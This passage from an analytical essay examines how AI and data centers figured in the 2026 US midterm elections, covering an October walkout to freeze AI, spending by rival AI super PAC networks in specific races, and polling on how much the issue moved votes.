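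The October 20 walkout was closer to a popular movement, but it leaned clearly to the left. The organising group, Irreplaceable, at first listed 18 partners on its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, including the Women's March, the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Public Citizen. By mid-October it had added four more, including New York Communities for Change and the Campus Climate Network. A few partners, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI, but none of the 22 is a conservative organisation. Regular *War Room* listeners would probably not march with one of them, Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the immigration enforcement agency. The page quoted only two politicians, Sanders and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut.

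Students in the Boston area planned to take part, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). In San Francisco, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and asked Congress for more thoughtful regulation as well as a freeze, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported. There seems to be no reliable national figure for turnout. An earlier "Stop the AI Race" rally, held outside a big software conference in San Francisco two days after the assembly, drew only about two dozen people, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

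Irreplaceable compared the walkout to June 12, 1982, when about a million people filled Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The freeze also shows that a policy can be very popular without deciding how people vote for president. Around 70% of Americans supported it, and it won in most of the states that voted on it in 1982. Two years later, Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

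The third effort directly targeted the elections. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that on October 7 Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations. The same day, a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance announced a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. The groups making the demands were progressive, however, as Gold's headline suggests.

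Sanders and Bannon had shared a program, but the campaigning that followed mostly divided along the usual lines. Bannon's side already had its own outlet, Humans First.

### Two networks of AI money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

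Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national AI standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a large venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. His company, Anthropic, has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections. (A gift like that can still free other money for campaigning.)

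People from the AI companies funded both sides, which fits poorly with the populist story. A voter who disliked AI money in politics could not avoid it by choosing the candidate who favored regulation.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. He says the PACs stepped back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman seemed to agree in October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

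Another possible explanation for the early spending is that $1 million has more influence in a safe district's primary than in a close general election. The primary more or less picks the member of Congress, and relatively few people vote in it. In a close general election, the same amount competes with heavy party spending and advertising. A group that cared only about influence might therefore spend early even if AI were popular. Still, Leading the Future had money left. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and ended the elections with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

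At the assembly, Sanders asked AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target supporters of AI limits. Leading the Future instead spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Spending on safe seats makes a PAC look more powerful than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, is the clearest example. It claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

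The threat of such spending may have kept some candidates quiet about AI. Three days after the assembly, Common Dreams' *F\*ck the Consultants* (2026) carried a complaint that candidates were avoiding the subject "for fear of unleashing attack ads". But campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states, and Democrats accounted for $234 million of it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) took these figures from a memo by the advocacy group Climate Power, which cited the firm AdImpact. The total was almost four times what the AI super PACs spent on everything.

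### The races where AI was an issue

According to Sataua, the AI groups fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for the 12th District, a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost that primary. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what the district's voters thought of regulation. Leading the Future could still call it a warning to other legislators. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, which suggests there are limits to what campaign spending can achieve.

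The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. No Democrat had won a Senate race in the state since 1998. Two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, by Sataua's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used that support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline," and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

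In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed unexpected parties. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, spent three times as much supporting his Republican opponent.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
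| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Graham (R) | Andrews (D) won |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 against her later | Don Davis (D) won |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D); $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) won |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) won |

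The figures for North Carolina, Colorado and Kansas come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In North Carolina, Leading the Future paid for the early support and Guardrails Alliance paid for the later attacks. In Colorado, the money came from Public First.

The side that wanted stronger rules won in North Carolina and Colorado and lost in Florida and the New York primary. A candidate's party predicted the result much better, since the Democrat won all five general elections in the table. Kansas is the most useful comparison with South Carolina. It had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932, and AI groups spent only $81,000 there, yet its seat changed hands just as South Carolina's did, so something much bigger than AI money drove both results.

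Part of the Kansas money paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The warning did not save the seat, though a campaign that small probably could not have made much difference.

Three Republicans who had worked on AI or data center legislation got no obvious electoral benefit from it. Evans, who had co-written the Ratepayer Protection Act, lost. Jon Husted, who tried to get it through the Senate, lost in Ohio, where cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out. Susan Collins, who had co-sponsored the amendment that saved state AI laws, lost in Maine despite $810,000 from an AI group. They might have lost by more without that work.

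Supporters of AI limits nevertheless read the results as a rebuke to the industry. The In These Times opinion article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* argued that the industry's money had hurt the candidates it supported. Graham's loss doesn't establish this, because she might not have done better without the money. Andrews's nickname for her is a reason to suspect that the money hurt her, but it isn't proof.

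Other rich donors did badly too. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. These losses could fit Reich's idea that voters are angry at the rich in general and see AI as one example. But anger at billionaires evidently does not guarantee support for taxing them, since a wealth tax was trailing the morning after the election in California, one of the most Democratic states.

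### How much AI moved votes

Studies of why people voted as they did seem at first to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI drove the votes of 1% of people, making it "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in exit polls (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

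Both figures can be right. In Buchanan's account, AI was competing with everything else that might drive a vote, but a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. A woman who votes mainly because of prices may also consider the data center near her house a major factor, and she would be included in the CBS figure but not in Cygnal's 1%.

A rough calculation shows how little the 1% could do by itself. If 80% of those voters chose Democrats and 20% chose Republicans, AI would add this much to the Democratic margin:

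1% × (80% − 20%) = 0.6 percentage points

Andrews won by 4.4 points and Davis by 3.3, so neither would have lost without it. But the calculation leaves out voters who cared most about the cost of living and partly blamed data centers for it. In Hart Research's survey for Climate Power, voters in battleground districts blamed AI data centers for worsening energy prices more than any other factor, including oil and gas companies and Trump. AI may therefore have influenced many people who would not name it as their main reason for voting.

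In the same survey, neither party led on data centers in August, but Democrats had a 21-point advantage by Election Day. The change is large, but Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose how to present the findings. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thought anger about data centers had helped Democrats win, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Democrats' heavy spending on advertisements about data centers may have persuaded voters, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may have told the pollster that they trusted Democrats on this issue too.

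CBS News found that most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans over Democrats. This is perhaps the most important finding for anyone who expects AI to break up the parties.

Voters did act on the issue when data centers were directly on the ballot. On the same day, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local measures on data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the restrictions.

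These measures are not a representative sample of the country. A question usually reaches a local ballot because someone already objects strongly enough to put it there, and a town that welcomes its data center has no reason to hold a vote. The results show that opposition can win in both Republican and Democratic places, but not that 40 out of 41 American towns would reject a data center.

They also reveal little about opinion on superintelligence, or even on AI. The objections to data centers in Buchanan's focus groups didn't depend on a view about whether machines will escape human control. People called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some worried about surveillance. When the moderators explained that data centers run services such as GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be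 built.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. He did not see this as a mandate for Sanders's approach to data centers. Some parts of the country want the investment, and he thought a national ban on construction would be a mistake. He noticed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had become more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

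Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts farther away, before and after the proposal became public. If Republican candidates lost more ground in the nearby precincts, prices and Trump's popularity could not easily explain the difference, because both groups of voters had the same president and faced the same prices. The comparison would still measure only the effect of a nearby proposal. Measuring support for a pause or a ban would require putting that question on the ballot, which did not happen in November 2026.
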